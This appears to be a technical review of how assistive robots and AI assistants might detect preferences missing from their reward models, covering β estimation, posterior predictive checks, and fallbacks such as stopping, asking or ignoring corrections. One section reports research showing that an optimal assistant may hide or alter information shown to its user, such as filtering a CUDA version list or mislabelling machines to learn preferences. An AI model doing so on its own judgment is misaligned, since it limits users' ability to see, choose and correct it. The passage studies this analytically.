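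Suppose a robot knows only about height above the table, people can push it down or sideways, and λ = 1. A push of 10 units down and 1 sideways has a squared strength of 101. A push of 10 straight down would have had the same effect on height with a squared strength of 100, so β̂ = 2 / (2 · 1) = 1. If the person instead pushes 10 units sideways and 1 down, the squared strength is still 101, but a push of 1 straight down would have had the same effect on height with a squared strength of 1, so β̂ = 2 / (2 · 100) = 0.01. The person pushed equally hard both times, but almost none of the effort in the second push went into changing the height.

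To interpret β̂, the robot needs examples. Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew whether each push concerned a feature in the model. From these they estimated how β̂ is distributed for explained and for unexplained corrections. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to turn a new β̂ into a probability that the correction is explained. It learns according to

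new θ̂ = θ̂ − α · w · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

where θ̂ is its current estimate of the weights, Φ lists the features, α sets the speed of learning and w is the probability that the correction is explained, given β̂ and the change in features. In this version, the weights are costs, so a push that brings the cup closer to the table raises the cost of being far from it. Earlier methods in effect set w = 1 for every push. With w near 0, the robot keeps its old weights.

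People often change several features by accident, so Bobu and colleagues calculate β̂ separately for each one.

### Tests with people

Bobu and colleagues first tested the joint belief on demonstrations. Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's model contained three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

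When the participants tried to avoid the laptop, which the model represented, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. In the example that Bobu and colleagues highlight, β peaked at 100, the highest value on the grid. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, the peak fell to about 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop, but the inferred weights were still correct.

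The participants also tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature represented. The robot's belief then spread almost evenly over the 19 weight vectors and concentrated on the lowest values of β. This happened with a single highlighted demonstration and was even clearer with all 12 together. This is the intended result. However, some demonstrations from a different starting position also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot misinterpreted them.

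For physical corrections, 12 more people each pushed the arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The arm didn't learn during these trials. Bobu and colleagues calculated β̂ afterwards for different sets of features, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained depending on which features they included. On average, β̂ was significantly higher for explained corrections (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The values for unexplained pushes were close to 0, while those for explained pushes varied widely because some people pushed more efficiently than others.

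This test compares averages, so it doesn't measure the share of individual pushes that the robot would classify correctly. Classifying them matters because even unexplained pushes noticeably changed the features in the robot's model in this test, and a robot that learned equally from every push would have changed its weights in response.

In a final study, the robot learned while people corrected it. Twelve new participants, ten of them with a technical background, each completed four tasks with two versions of the robot. One version used the fixed-β rule, with w = 1, and the other used estimated β̂. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's model contained the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Before each task, participants saw the robot's faulty movement and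 the movement they should teach it, so everyone had the same goal.

The main measure was regret, the difference in features between the ideal movement and the robot's actual movement. A second measure was the total distance that the robot's weights travelled while it learned. A large distance suggests that the robot kept changing its weights back and forth.

| Measure | Feature missing from the model | Feature in the model |
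|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Distance travelled by the weights | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

Estimating β therefore reduced the harm from unexplained corrections, with no detectable disadvantage when the corrections were explained. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a small disadvantage.

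Participants also answered survey questions on a seven-point scale. They reported significantly less unintended learning, such as having to undo changes they hadn't meant to make, with estimated β (F(1,7) = 9.15, p = 0.0046). The printed figures don't quite match, because an F of 9.15 with 1 and 7 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.02, but either value is significant at the usual 5% level. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly on whether the robot completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or seemed to understand how they wanted it done (p = 0.46).

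The two null results make sense. If the robot has no feature for the angle of the cup, discarding a correction to that angle stops it from learning something false about the table but doesn't teach it to hold the cup upright. People may notice that they have less to undo and still feel that the robot doesn't understand them.

### Later versions

Zurek and colleagues adapted the idea to goals and movements that are still in progress. For each known goal, their robot calculates how much the person's path so far has added to the lowest possible cost of the whole task:

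extra cost = cost so far + lowest cost of finishing from here − lowest cost from the start

The robot then estimates β̂ = tk / (2 · extra cost), where t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions of the robot's action. The formula includes t because even a person heading for a known goal makes more small errors the longer they steer. The robot flags a missing goal if β̂ is below ε for every goal it knows. In the case study, the robot updated its estimates twice a second. When the person headed for a known goal, β̂ rose for that goal and stayed low for the other. It stayed low for both when the person headed for an unknown goal or poured from the cup, a skill the robot didn't know. *GUIDER* (2026) describes this method in its survey of ways to make a robot's estimate of intent useful for assistance.

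To find features that a person's demonstrations have failed to teach, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the single β with one for each feature. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay no attention to a nearby laptop, even though they care about it. Their β would then be high for the angle of the cup and near 0 for distance from the laptop. From the demonstrations alone, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't attending to it.

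To find such features, the robot measures how much each one varies between demonstrations. If the cup stays upright every time but its distance from the laptop varies widely, the person is probably neglecting the laptop. Features differ in how much variation counts as wide, so Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrations with and without attention to each feature and compare the real variation with both. The robot then asks for demonstrations that deal with the neglected features. In simulations with four relevant features, this approach generally recovered the reward better than asking about random features.

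Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real robot arm. Demonstrations improved the learned reward when the robot named the neglected feature and made it slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance. The researchers chose the feature, so the robot always named the right one. The result is therefore evidence that naming the neglected feature helps, but not that the method can detect it. The method also assumes that every relevant feature is already on a list of candidates. It could detect that a person had neglected the laptop only if the laptop was on the list, because otherwise it would have no variation to measure.

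### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check is a more general way to test whether a model fits. Statisticians use the fitted model to simulate new data and see whether the real data look typical of the simulations. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) cites work on these checks by George Box (1980), Donald Rubin (1984), and Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern (1996).

An assistant could check its model by repeatedly drawing a θ from its current belief and simulating a user with that θ. It chooses a statistic, such as the number of sideways steps, and calculates the share of simulated users whose value is at least as extreme as the real user's. If that share, the p-value, is very small, the model has failed to reproduce something about the user.

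In the wall example, with β fixed at 2, a simulated user steps sideways four times out of four with probability 0.117⁴, about 0.0002. The probability is the same for "tall" and "low", so the check fails whatever the assistant believes about the height.

The result of the check depends heavily on the statistic. Suppose the designer had chosen the number of blocks broken minus the number added, which is 0 for the real user. Simulated users mostly score above 0 if they want a low wall and below 0 if they want a tall one, so with the belief at 50%, about half of them score 0 or more. The p-value is about 0.5 and the check passes, although hardly any simulated user behaved like the real one. *Bayesian Workflow* offers no general rule for choosing checks or for deciding when a failed one should lead to a new model. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine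 Learning* (2026) adds that passing isn't enough to validate a model, and that a failure may come from inaccurate inference as well as from a model that can't produce the data.

Still, a well-chosen statistic can reveal omissions that β misses. Suppose a user wants a low wall and a clear view. In forty actions they break 35 blocks and step sideways five times, each time just after the assistant has placed a block in front of them. A user with β = 2 who wanted only a low wall would step sideways about 12% of the time, so the totals look normal. The best β for "low" is about 2.2, so the assistant flags nothing. But if the assistant checks what the user does just after it blocks their view, it finds five sideways steps out of five, which have a probability of about 0.00002 under the model. *Bayesian Workflow* recommends checking groups of data that the model doesn't distinguish, which here means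 separating the user's actions by whether the assistant had just blocked the view. The designer would have to think of this grouping, which is easier than writing down a reward for the view but requires some of the same foresight.

The flag rule can also fire when a check passes. In the example of twenty actions with ten sideways steps, if β can be 0 or 2, the assistant's belief moves almost entirely to β = 0, so its simulated users act at random. About 9% of them take ten or more sideways steps, so the observed behaviour passes a check at the 5% level. It passes because the model treats the user as random, which is the low β that the flag rule detects. An assistant that infers β should therefore inspect its value even when the simulations match the user's behaviour.

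The model also passes the check a little too easily because the assistant fits and tests it on the same data. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) lists several corrections, including checks on held-out data. It also cites Gelman and colleagues' view that these checks should measure how a model and the data differ, not test whether the model is true. That suits an assistant, whose model of a person will always be false in some details. A designer can learn more from seeing that the user keeps stepping sideways after the assistant places a block than from a low β.

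*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a failed check may offer little guidance on how to build a better model. Its method provides another way to make predictions once it detects a problem, but assumes that observations are independent given the model's parameters. That assumption rarely holds in an assistance game, and posterior predictive checks don't need it.

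### A "none of these" hypothesis

The assistant could also treat the possibility that Θ is wrong as a separate hypothesis. It would then assign probabilities to "tall", "low" and "none of these", and a high probability for "none of these" would be the flag. This gives the assistant a probability that its model is missing something, which neither β nor a p-value provides.

To update that probability, the assistant needs to predict how a user would behave if none of its rewards were right. The missing preference is unknown, so the prediction is usually vague, such as giving every action the same probability. In the wall example, this is the same as setting β = 0. If the prior for "none of these" is 50%, four sideways steps raise the probability to 98.5%, as in the table above. With a prior of 1%, four steps raise it only to about 40%, and a fifth raises it to 65%.

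Bobu and colleagues' fast method for physical corrections already contains a hypothesis of this kind. It assumes that an unexplained push changes the features at random, usually by small amounts, and a parameter ν sets how small. If ν is close to 0, the probability is spread over such a wide range of changes that each one gets almost none. If ν is very large, only tiny changes are likely, and real corrections are bigger than that. In both cases, the robot treats every push as explained. Bobu and colleagues set ν using their labelled corrections, and they list the lack of an automatic way to set it as a limitation.

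In a large game, this choice can decide the result. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has over 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. They measured how well several human models predicted real players by cross-entropy, the average of −ln P over the players' actions, where P is the probability the model gave each action (assuming they used natural logarithms, as is usual). Lower scores are better. A "none of these" hypothesis that spread its probability evenly over 20,000 actions would score about 9.9.

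| Prediction of a player building alone | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Reward-based model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 12.23 |
| Even spread over 20,000 actions | 9.9 |
| Reward-based model trained with AlphaZero, which plans ahead | 6.85 |
| Even spread over 50 possible actions (hypothetical) | 3.9 |
| Model combining planning with imitation | 1.98 |

Every player's goal was in Θ, so "none of these" was false for all of them. An assistant using the PPO model would still have accepted it, because the model predicted real players worse than a uniform distribution over all 20,000 actions did. With the AlphaZero model, the assistant would have rejected "none of these" if that hypothesis spread probability evenly over all 20,000 actions, but accepted it if the spread included only the 50 or so that were possible. Only the model that had learned from real players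 predicted them clearly better than both versions of "none of these". The same problem affects β, since a user whom the human model predicts badly will seem to have a low β under every goal.

Inferring β and testing "none of these" can lead to different conclusions about a clumsy user. Suppose someone wants a low wall but often presses the wrong key, so that in forty actions they break 24 blocks, step sideways eight times and add eight blocks. Uniformly random behaviour predicts these actions about 17,500 times better than "low" does at a fixed β of 2, so an assistant that gave "none of these" a prior of 1% would conclude that "low" was wrong. If the assistant inferred β instead, it would find that "low" with β = 0.64 fits about 140 times better than random behaviour, while "tall" fits no better than random. It would correctly conclude that the user wants a low wall and is making many mistakes.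 It would also raise a flag if the threshold ε were 1, but not if it were 0.5.

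## Why some omissions go unnoticed and some flags are false

The flag measures how well the assistant's model predicts the user, which is only an indirect sign of whether a preference is missing. The model can predict a user well even when they act on a preference that Θ omits, and it can predict a user badly even when Θ includes all their preferences.

### Omissions that another reward explains

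Suppose the user who wants a tall wall and a view breaks four top blocks to look through the gaps. As in the previous section, β is either 0 or 2, and the four combinations of θ and β start out equally likely.

| Top blocks broken | Probability of "low" | Probability of β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.570 |
| 2 | 0.886 | 0.772 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 0.898 |
| 4 | 0.979 | 0.958 |

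The assistant raises no flag, because "low" with a high β fits the four breaks well. It then removes the rest of the row. When the same user stepped sideways four times, the probability of β = 0 rose to 0.985. The preference was the same in both cases, so whether the assistant detects the omission depends on how the user acts on that preference. With three breaks and one sideways step, the assistant still raises no flag. With two of each, β = 0 is slightly more probable than β = 2 under "low", and the rule as written only just raises a flag.

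Bobu and colleagues found the same failure when real people demonstrated keeping the cup away from the body, starting from a different position. Some participants took the shortest path that avoided their body and ignored the laptop. In the example of this that the paper highlights, the robot correctly reported low confidence in every hypothesis. Other participants also stayed well clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these demonstrations, with high confidence, that the person cared only about the laptop. When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed low, with a slight lean towards the laptop.

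Bobu and colleagues point out that a robot in this position may still do the task well using the correlated feature. This works as long as the laptop stays where it was. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the robot will steer around it and may carry the coffee straight past the person's chest.

They describe this kind of mistake as perhaps the biggest limitation of their method, and they expect it to get worse as the reward model gets richer, because a richer model is more likely to contain some reward that explains the input. In the wall example, suppose Θ contained every possible arrangement of blocks. The user's current arrangement would then always be one of the goals in Θ, and under that goal all their block actions so far would be correct, unless they had undone their own work. If a user breaks a block and then puts it back, one of the two actions must be a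 mistake under any goal.

The flag rule makes this worse, because it uses the most probable β for each θ and ignores how probable θ is. A house with four random holes in its front wall may be a very unlikely goal, but if it's in Θ and fits the user's actions, the rule won't fire. A designer could instead use the overall probability of a low β, as in the table above, so that far-fetched goals count for less. This helps only if the prior gives those goals little weight, and it doesn't help when the goal that fits is plausible, such as "low".

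### Users who don't correct the assistant

The detector also works only if the user reacts to what the model omits. To make a gap in a tall wall, the user must give up one correct block, which is worth 1. If seeing past the wall is worth only 0.5 to them, they do better to leave it alone and build elsewhere. The assistant then sees only correct placements and becomes more confident in its model. If it blocks the user's view ten times in this way, the user loses 5 in total without ever correcting it.

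Other users will walk around the obstacle. In the simplified wall example, the only reason to step sideways is to see, so the step looks odd. In a real building game, people walk all the time because they can only reach nearby blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues report that movement usually makes up more than half of an assistant's actions in their Minecraft game. If players move a similar amount, a few extra steps would be hard to notice.

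The studies of corrections in the previous section can't show how often people put up with a nuisance, because Bobu and colleagues told their participants what to correct.

### Users who can't see what they would correct

Some users would object if they knew what the assistant had done. In most of the work on assistance games, both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, let each player see only part of it, and asked whether an assistant that fully shares the person's goals would ever hide information from them. An action counts as interference if some other action has the same effect on the world and earns the same immediate reward, but tells the person more. (One signal tells the person more than another if they could reconstruct the second from the first without knowing the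 state, but not the first from the second.)

Emmons and colleagues proved that the best possible assistant sometimes has to interfere with what the user sees. One reason is that the assistant knows something it has no other way to communicate. In their example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the user's other software. Its best strategy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that whatever the user picks will work. The assistant doesn't need to do this if it has no private information, or if it can send the user unlimited messages without penalty. Emmons and colleagues think the problem still matters in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

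The assistant may also interfere to find out what the user wants. Suppose a user strongly prefers either computers built for graphics chips or computers built for ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose one for them. Only ordinary ones are available now, so the user's choice between them reveals nothing about this preference. The assistant can learn it by displaying one of the machines as built for graphics chips and watching which one the user picks. The assistant still has this incentive if it can send messages to the user, but not if both sides can send messages freely or if the user is willing to pick a machine they like less as a signal.

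Finally, the user may make better decisions with less information. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two options for a command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which option is better, leaving the user to value that option at its average of 4. A Boltzmann-rational user with β = 1 makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. The user's expected reward is 4 × 0.982 = 3.93 with the summary and (1 × 0.731 + 7 × 0.999) / 2 = 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant does slightly better to withhold the manual. For every value of β, there is some game in which the assistant does better to withhold information, even if neither player has any private information.

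The assistant that builds a wall in front of the user blocks the view by accident, because no θ in Θ gives the view any value. Placing the block doesn't meet the definition of interference, since no other action would produce the same wall and leave the view open. In Emmons and colleagues' examples, by contrast, the person's reward is in Θ, and the assistant hides something because doing so serves that reward. Free communication removes the incentive to hide CUDA versions, but telling the wall-building assistant "I want to see" wouldn't help, because nothing in its Θ corresponds to that message.

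But the two problems can combine. Suppose the user wants one of the incompatible versions to reproduce an old bug, and the assistant's reward model doesn't account for this. If the full list were on the screen, the user would pick that version, and the assistant would see a choice that none of its rewards explained. Because the assistant has removed the version from the list, the user can't make the choice that would have revealed the omission. Emmons and colleagues show that a person who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate beliefs about the world, so this user might well guess what happened, but they still couldn't select the missing version.

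### Flags caused by the human model

A wrong human model can also lower β, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this case from an omitted preference.

One of their own tests produced a borderline case. Participants had to keep a cup of coffee close to the table, a goal the robot's model could represent. The model added up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the best path lowers the cup at once and then moves it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which is natural with a cup of coffee but makes the sum larger than it needs to be. From a single demonstration, the robot favoured several hypotheses without settling on the right one. From all 12 demonstrations, it found the right weights with a reasonably high β.

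The error can be far larger in a complex task, as the cross-entropies from the Minecraft study by Laidlaw and colleagues showed. The table converts them into the typical probability assigned to a real player's action. It also adds a model based purely on imitation and gives how much of the house each model completed in five minutes of playing alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | Typical probability of a real action | House completed after 5 minutes |
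|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 1 in 205,000 | 96% |
| Reward-based, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 1 in 940 | 97% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 1 in 7 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 1 in 7 | 44% |
| Real players | – | – | 42% |

The PPO model approximates the Boltzmann-rational formula that the flag rule relies on. It predicts players badly, partly because it builds more than twice as fast as they do. Players pause, wander and place blocks in an inefficient order, and the model gives this behaviour a low probability under every possible house.

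Replacing the formula with an imitation model would prevent most of these false alarms, but it could also hide real omissions, because an imitation model learns what people do without learning why. Suppose the recorded players often stepped sideways to see past walls, so that sideways steps made up 40% of their actions in situations like the wall example. A model trained on those recordings would give four steps in a row a probability of 2.6%, compared with 1.2% for a user who picks among the three actions at random. The assistant would therefore raise no flag, although the recorded players wanted to see past walls just as much as this user does. A more accurate human model is better for detecting omissions only if its accuracy comes from the right explanation of people's behaviour.

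### Options the user didn't have

The assistant can also be wrong about which actions the user was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger bag next to it will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

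This choice raises no flag, since a taste for flashy packaging explains it. In other cases the same kind of error does raise one. Suppose a user wants a low wall but doesn't know that the game lets players break blocks. They can only add a block, which makes things worse, or step sideways, which does no harm. At β = 2 such a user steps sideways 88% of the time. An assistant that thinks they could have broken a block expects a sideways step only 12% of the time, so after four sideways steps it gives β = 0 a probability of 0.985, the same as for the user who wanted a view. This flag is false, and the assistant also discards useful evidence. If it had known the user's real options, the four steps would have favoured "low" over "tall" by about 3,000 to 1.

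Freedman and colleagues used simulations to test how much such errors matter. A simulated person showed a robot a path through a grid containing patches of lava, and the robot tried to infer how much the person disliked lava and how much they wanted to finish quickly. The true reward was always among the robot's hypotheses. When the researchers randomly chose the person's options and the options the robot assumed the person had, the median loss was zero for every type of error they tested, because the robot's belief usually didn't shift enough to change its behaviour. The worst losses came when each set had options the other lacked and only the robot's set included the best path.

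A small, realistic error could still seriously mislead the robot. In another grid, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal square, as people naturally might on hearing the word "goal". They overlooked a path that avoided the lava and demonstrated a long one that crossed it. The robot assumed that they had considered the safe path and rejected it, so its belief about the reward was badly wrong.

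Freedman and colleagues note that one version of the problem is easy to detect. If the person does something that the robot's model rules out, the model must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should then switch to a safe default. This is sensible, but the person's action reveals an error in the list of options and doesn't show whether a preference is missing from Θ.

### People who are still learning

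The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* studies a person who is still learning what they want. In each round, the person suggests one of several options, the robot decides which option to take, and only the person sees the resulting reward.

Some learners look erratic even when they follow a simple rule, such as repeating an option after it pays off and switching after it doesn't. If one option pays off 70% of the time and the other 40%, a person following this rule will choose the better one only two-thirds of the time, however long they play. A robot that knows the rule can infer from each choice whether the previous option paid off. The paper proves that, when each reward is either 0 or 1, such a robot can do as well as if it had seen the rewards itself. A robot that assumes fixed preferences would instead attribute the person's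 behaviour to noise or to something missing from its model.

Other learners look more consistent than they should. If a person knows what they want and only makes random slips, the robot can take whichever option they suggest most often, and its total expected loss stays finite. The paper shows that this strategy can fail permanently with a person who always suggests the option that has given the best rewards so far. In the proof, one option has a known value and the other is uncertain. If the uncertain one gives low rewards early on, the person stops suggesting it, and once the person and the robot have both settled on the known option, neither tries the uncertain one again. The person's suggestions are then perfectly consistent, so the robot would infer a high β and raise no flag, even if the abandoned option was better. The paper's solution is for the robot to keep trying every option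 occasionally, but less often over time.

### When the user can't correct a confident assistant

An assistant can also be confidently wrong when the true goal is in Θ and the user behaves sensibly. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, a person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. A robot with a low prior belief in the first shape built the second whatever the person did.

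If the robot's prior belief in the first shape is 25% and it reads actions literally, a block at the side raises that belief to 40% at most, so the robot puts its own block on top. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit on the robot's belief an inference ceiling. In general, if k actions are equally good under the true goal, m are equally good under a rival goal, and the action taken is among both, the belief can't rise above

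m · b / (m · b + k · b′)

where b and b′ are the prior beliefs in the true goal and the rival.

The flag rule doesn't help here, because placing a block at the side is a good move under both shapes. The person could perhaps trigger the rule on purpose by making an absurd move, such as placing a block far away. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remark that a robot that sees such a move would typically lose situational confidence and choose not to act. That would at least stop the robot from finishing the wrong shape.

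Their own solution, treating the person's moves as deliberate signals, relies on a small difference in how a literal robot responds. If the robot sometimes makes mistakes, it is a little more likely to put its block at the side after a side block than to put it on top after a top block. This gives a person who wants the first shape a reason to start at the side, and one who wants the second a reason to start on top. A robot that knows this can treat a side block as a signal for the first shape, and its belief that the person wants that shape approaches 100% as the person's assumed rationality increases. The result applies to games in which every goal has its own distinct signal and sending the signal does not reduce the person's reward.

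This also deals with some false alarms caused by teaching. A user who wants a low wall might break a top block, put it back and break it again to draw attention to the top row. These three actions are about three times more probable at β = 0 than under "low" at β = 2, so an assistant that takes them literally raises a flag even though the user is trying especially hard to be clear.

But treating every action as a signal makes an omitted preference more dangerous. Suppose the person wants the second shape and places their block at the side only to keep seeing over the stack a little longer. The literal robot, with its belief at 40%, puts its block on top and completes the right shape. The robot that looks for signals becomes certain of the first shape and builds the wrong one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention earlier criticism that such robots depend too heavily on whether people intend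 to teach. They reply that these robots respond more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. This argument is good when the user knows how the robot will interpret each move, but much weaker otherwise.

### Telling the explanations apart

Repeated demonstrations separate random errors from everything else. The 12 demonstrations of keeping the cup near the table pointed to the right feature, although a single one didn't. A clumsy wall-builder's slips will average out over time. But a habit repeats as reliably as a preference, so more data from the same situation won't distinguish the two.

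Bobu and colleagues conclude that a robot with a rich reward model needs diverse data, because a wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain the person's behaviour across varied situations. In the wall example, suppose the user breaks four top blocks, walks to a spot where the wall no longer obstructs their view, and puts two of the blocks back. Putting them back increases the probability of β = 0 from 4% to 95%, and the assistant raises the flag it should have raised earlier.

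A change of situation can also help to explain a flag that the assistant has already raised. Three users who have each stepped sideways four times would react differently to two such changes:

| Reason for stepping sideways | The user learns how to break blocks | The wall no longer blocks the view |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a tall wall and a view | Keeps stepping sideways, or opens a gap and stops | Stops stepping sideways and builds |
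| Wants a low wall but didn't know how to break blocks | Breaks the whole row | Keeps stepping sideways |
| Habit | Keeps stepping sideways | Keeps stepping sideways |

But someone must already have thought of the view as a possible explanation to choose these tests. An assistant that varied its situations at random might find the right one by luck.

Direct questions can expose an omission even if they concern only preferences that the assistant can already represent. Suppose the assistant asks the user who broke four blocks whether they want a tall or a low wall, and they answer "tall". If the assistant treats the answer as certain, "low" can no longer explain the breaks, and β = 0 becomes about 190,000 times more probable than β = 2. If it instead allows a 5% chance that the user misspoke, it still puts about 70% on "low" with β = 2 and concludes that the answer was probably wrong. If it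 asks again, gets the same reply and treats the two answers as independent, the probability of β = 0 rises to about 90%.

Some explanations of a user's behaviour predict the same actions in every situation. A user who breaks a top block whenever the wall is in front of their face may want both a tall wall and a view, and be choosing well. Or they may want only a tall wall, but have a habit of breaking whatever is in front of them. No amount of behaviour, however varied, can show which explanation is true, yet the assistant should leave the gap open in the first case and fill it in the second. The user could say which is true, but the assistant would then also have to assume something about how accurately people report their own reasons.

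## Stopping, asking, ignoring or obeying

After an assistant flags human behaviour that its reward model can't explain, it still has to act, but it can't rely on that model. A fallback action is a cautious action that the assistant takes instead of the one it would choose using the model. It is meant to limit harm whatever the missing preference turns out to be, so it has to work tolerably well even for preferences that nobody has listed.

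Four simple responses to unexplained behaviour are stopping, ignoring it and carrying on, asking the user, and obeying the user's orders exactly. The table shows how each one does in three situations from the wall example. In the first two columns, the user wants a tall wall and a view. In the last, the user wants a low wall, doesn't care about the view and has set off a false alarm by pressing the wrong keys.

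| Fallback | The next block would block the view | The wall already blocks the view | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The view stays open | The user still can't see | The user loses the assistant's help |
| Ignore and carry on | The assistant blocks the view | The user still can't see | The work continues |
| Ask | The view stays open if the user answers | The user can request a gap | The user answers a needless question |
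| Obey | The view stays open if the user objects in time | The user can order a gap | The assistant carries out the user's slips |

### Stopping

An agent can stop without knowing what its reward model is missing, and stopping does no harm if the world is acceptable as it stands. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can always stop safely. In each round, the agent sees an input x and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The distance ‖x‖ measures how unfamiliar the input is, and the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.

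Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret, where regret is the reward it misses compared with the best choice in each round. In their proof, the reward for committing on input x is 1 − L‖x‖, where L is a positive constant and ‖x‖ measures how unfamiliar the input is. Very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average of ‖x‖ is infinite.

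They also proved that caution can't always succeed. Suppose a task lasts T rounds and every input lies at distance T. Committing might always earn 1, or it might always earn 1 − LT, and the agent can find out only by committing. Doing so once risks a loss of about LT, while never doing so may forgo a total reward of T. Their algorithm commits only near familiar inputs, and only where the evidence hasn't shown that committing does harm. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, its average regret per round tends to zero.

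An assistant in an assistance game is worse off than this agent in two ways. First, the agent observes a noisy version of its reward after committing, whereas the assistant never sees the reward. Second, abstaining doesn't always earn the assistant 0. If the wall already blocks the view, the user loses just as much while the assistant does nothing. A robot arm that freezes while pressing against someone is a more serious case.

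The assistant could undo its latest work instead of stopping. But then it has to decide how far back to go, and each false alarm may remove some correct blocks.

### Ignoring the correction

Bobu and colleagues suggest different responses for different settings. If a person and a robot are doing a task together, such as moving an object, the robot might stop and ask for clarification. If the robot works close to a person who corrects it from time to time, it might discard any correction it can't explain and carry on with its planned task.

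The user study showed that discarding the correction prevents false learning, but doing so can also prolong the problem the person was trying to fix. Suppose someone pushes a robot arm away because it is carrying hot coffee too close to their face. The robot has no feature for this distance, so it ignores the push and returns to its planned path, and it does the same after a second push.

Bobu and colleagues also describe two gradual versions. In one, the robot averages over β when it plans. If the robot is certain that β = 0, the correction doesn't change its belief over θ, so it effectively ignores the correction. If one θ explains the correction perfectly and the others don't, the robot switches to that θ.

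In the other version, the robot multiplies each cost by β, so that hypotheses that explain the person well count for more. With rewards instead of costs, it picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ b(θ, β) · β · R(a; θ)

In the wall example, four sideways steps raised the probability of β = 0 to 98.5% and left 1.5% on β = 2. A block in one of the lower rows is worth +1 under both "tall" and "low", so its weighted value is 0.015 · 2 · 1 = 0.03. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the assistant still places the block in front of the user's eyes. Low confidence shrinks the reward but doesn't make it negative, so the assistant would stop only if acting also carried a penalty that β didn't shrink, such as 0.1 per block.

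The weighting matters when the hypotheses disagree. Suppose the assistant gives "tall" a probability of 60% with β = 0.5, and "low" 40% with β = 2. The ordinary expected reward for breaking a top block is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The weighted value is 0.4 · 2 − 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.5, so the assistant breaks the block. Bobu and colleagues describe this as giving priority to the parts of the task the robot is most certain about. That is sensible if a high β reflects a real preference, but a user who makes gaps to see through also gives "low" a high β.

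### Asking for help

A question is useful only if the user is there to answer it and the answer can convey something outside Θ. Asking whether the user wants a tall or a low wall can't reveal what is missing, and an assistant with a fixed Θ can't use a reply such as "I can't see".

Asking about the next action avoids this difficulty. If the assistant asks whether to place a particular block, the user will take the view into account when answering, and the assistant can follow the answer without knowing the reason for it. But each answer covers only one action, so the assistant needs a rule for applying it to similar ones.

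*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent has to ask for help. At each step, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, and the overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these chances over all steps. The agent never observes these chances. The aim is to be almost as safe as the mentor over the whole task while asking less and less often.

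The agent also needs a way to learn from answers about other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which means that if the mentor would take some action at an input x′, then taking it at a nearby input x is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do at x. The difference is at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

Even so, they proved that in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is certain to avoid one. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and lets the safe action vary between them, so an answer in one section gives no information about the next. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, which accumulates over a long task.

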